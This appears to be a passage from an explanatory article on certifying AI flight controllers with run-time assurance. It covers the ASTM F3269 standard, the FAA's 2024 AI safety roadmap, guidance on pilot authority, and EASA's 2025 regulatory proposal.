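Designers can comply without checking every command, because the monitor may check the controller's output, the aircraft's behaviour or both. A module that checks only the current state is acceptable if its margins are wide enough.

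The standard separates these requirements from recommendations, which use the word "should". It recommends that designers keep false alarms to an acceptable rate, prevent rapid switching, and avoid using run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed controller. The last recommendation supports Hobbs and colleagues' view that designers still need some confidence in the controller, but a designer could ignore it and still comply.

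The standard allows the complex function to be a commercial product whose source code is unavailable. The 2021 edition is also meant to let manufacturers upgrade the function after certification with as little new approval work as possible.

### Where the regulators stand

An engineer at the FAA, the US aviation regulator, helped write *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues on revising the standard. This does not mean the FAA has agreed to certify any aircraft that follows the standard. According to the standard, there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with complex functions when the committee wrote it.

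The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains that engineers normally trace each part of a design back to a requirement, but cannot do this for the thousands of weights in a neural network. The agency plans to gain experience with low-risk uses first, such as small drones, and to agree on methods with companies project by project. It treats AI that keeps learning in flight as a research topic.

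The roadmap also says that each new version of a trained AI must go through safety assurance. This could remove much of the benefit of run-time assurance, which is supposed to let engineers change the controller without repeating the safety case. This requirement and that benefit are compatible if the FAA accepts the decision module as the main evidence of safety for every version.

Taking control from a pilot raises a separate problem because, as the FAA VAIL Project's *Airplane Certification and its Effects on Digital Safety System Design* points out, aviation rules give the pilot in command final responsibility for the aircraft. A safety system cannot sensibly ask permission first, because whatever caused the danger may also have disabled the pilot. If its failure could be catastrophic, the system must also meet Level A, the most demanding assurance level. The project therefore recommends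 giving each safety system only one job, such as avoiding the ground, but this does not resolve conflicts between modules.

Two reports in the US transport department's library suggest that the method of approval is still unsettled. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) assesses run-time assurance among other techniques and concludes that aviation still needs new standards and certification processes for AI. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) instead builds a structured argument for the safety of a Level A system that uses AI to line an aircraft up with the runway.

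The European regulator, EASA, is writing general rules for AI in aviation to match the EU's AI Act, and published its first proposal in November 2025. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) explains that the proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works together with them (Level 2). A second proposal, planned for 2026, is to apply these rules to particular areas. An AI that flies an aircraft by itself, with only a decision module to overrule it, does not fit easily into either level.
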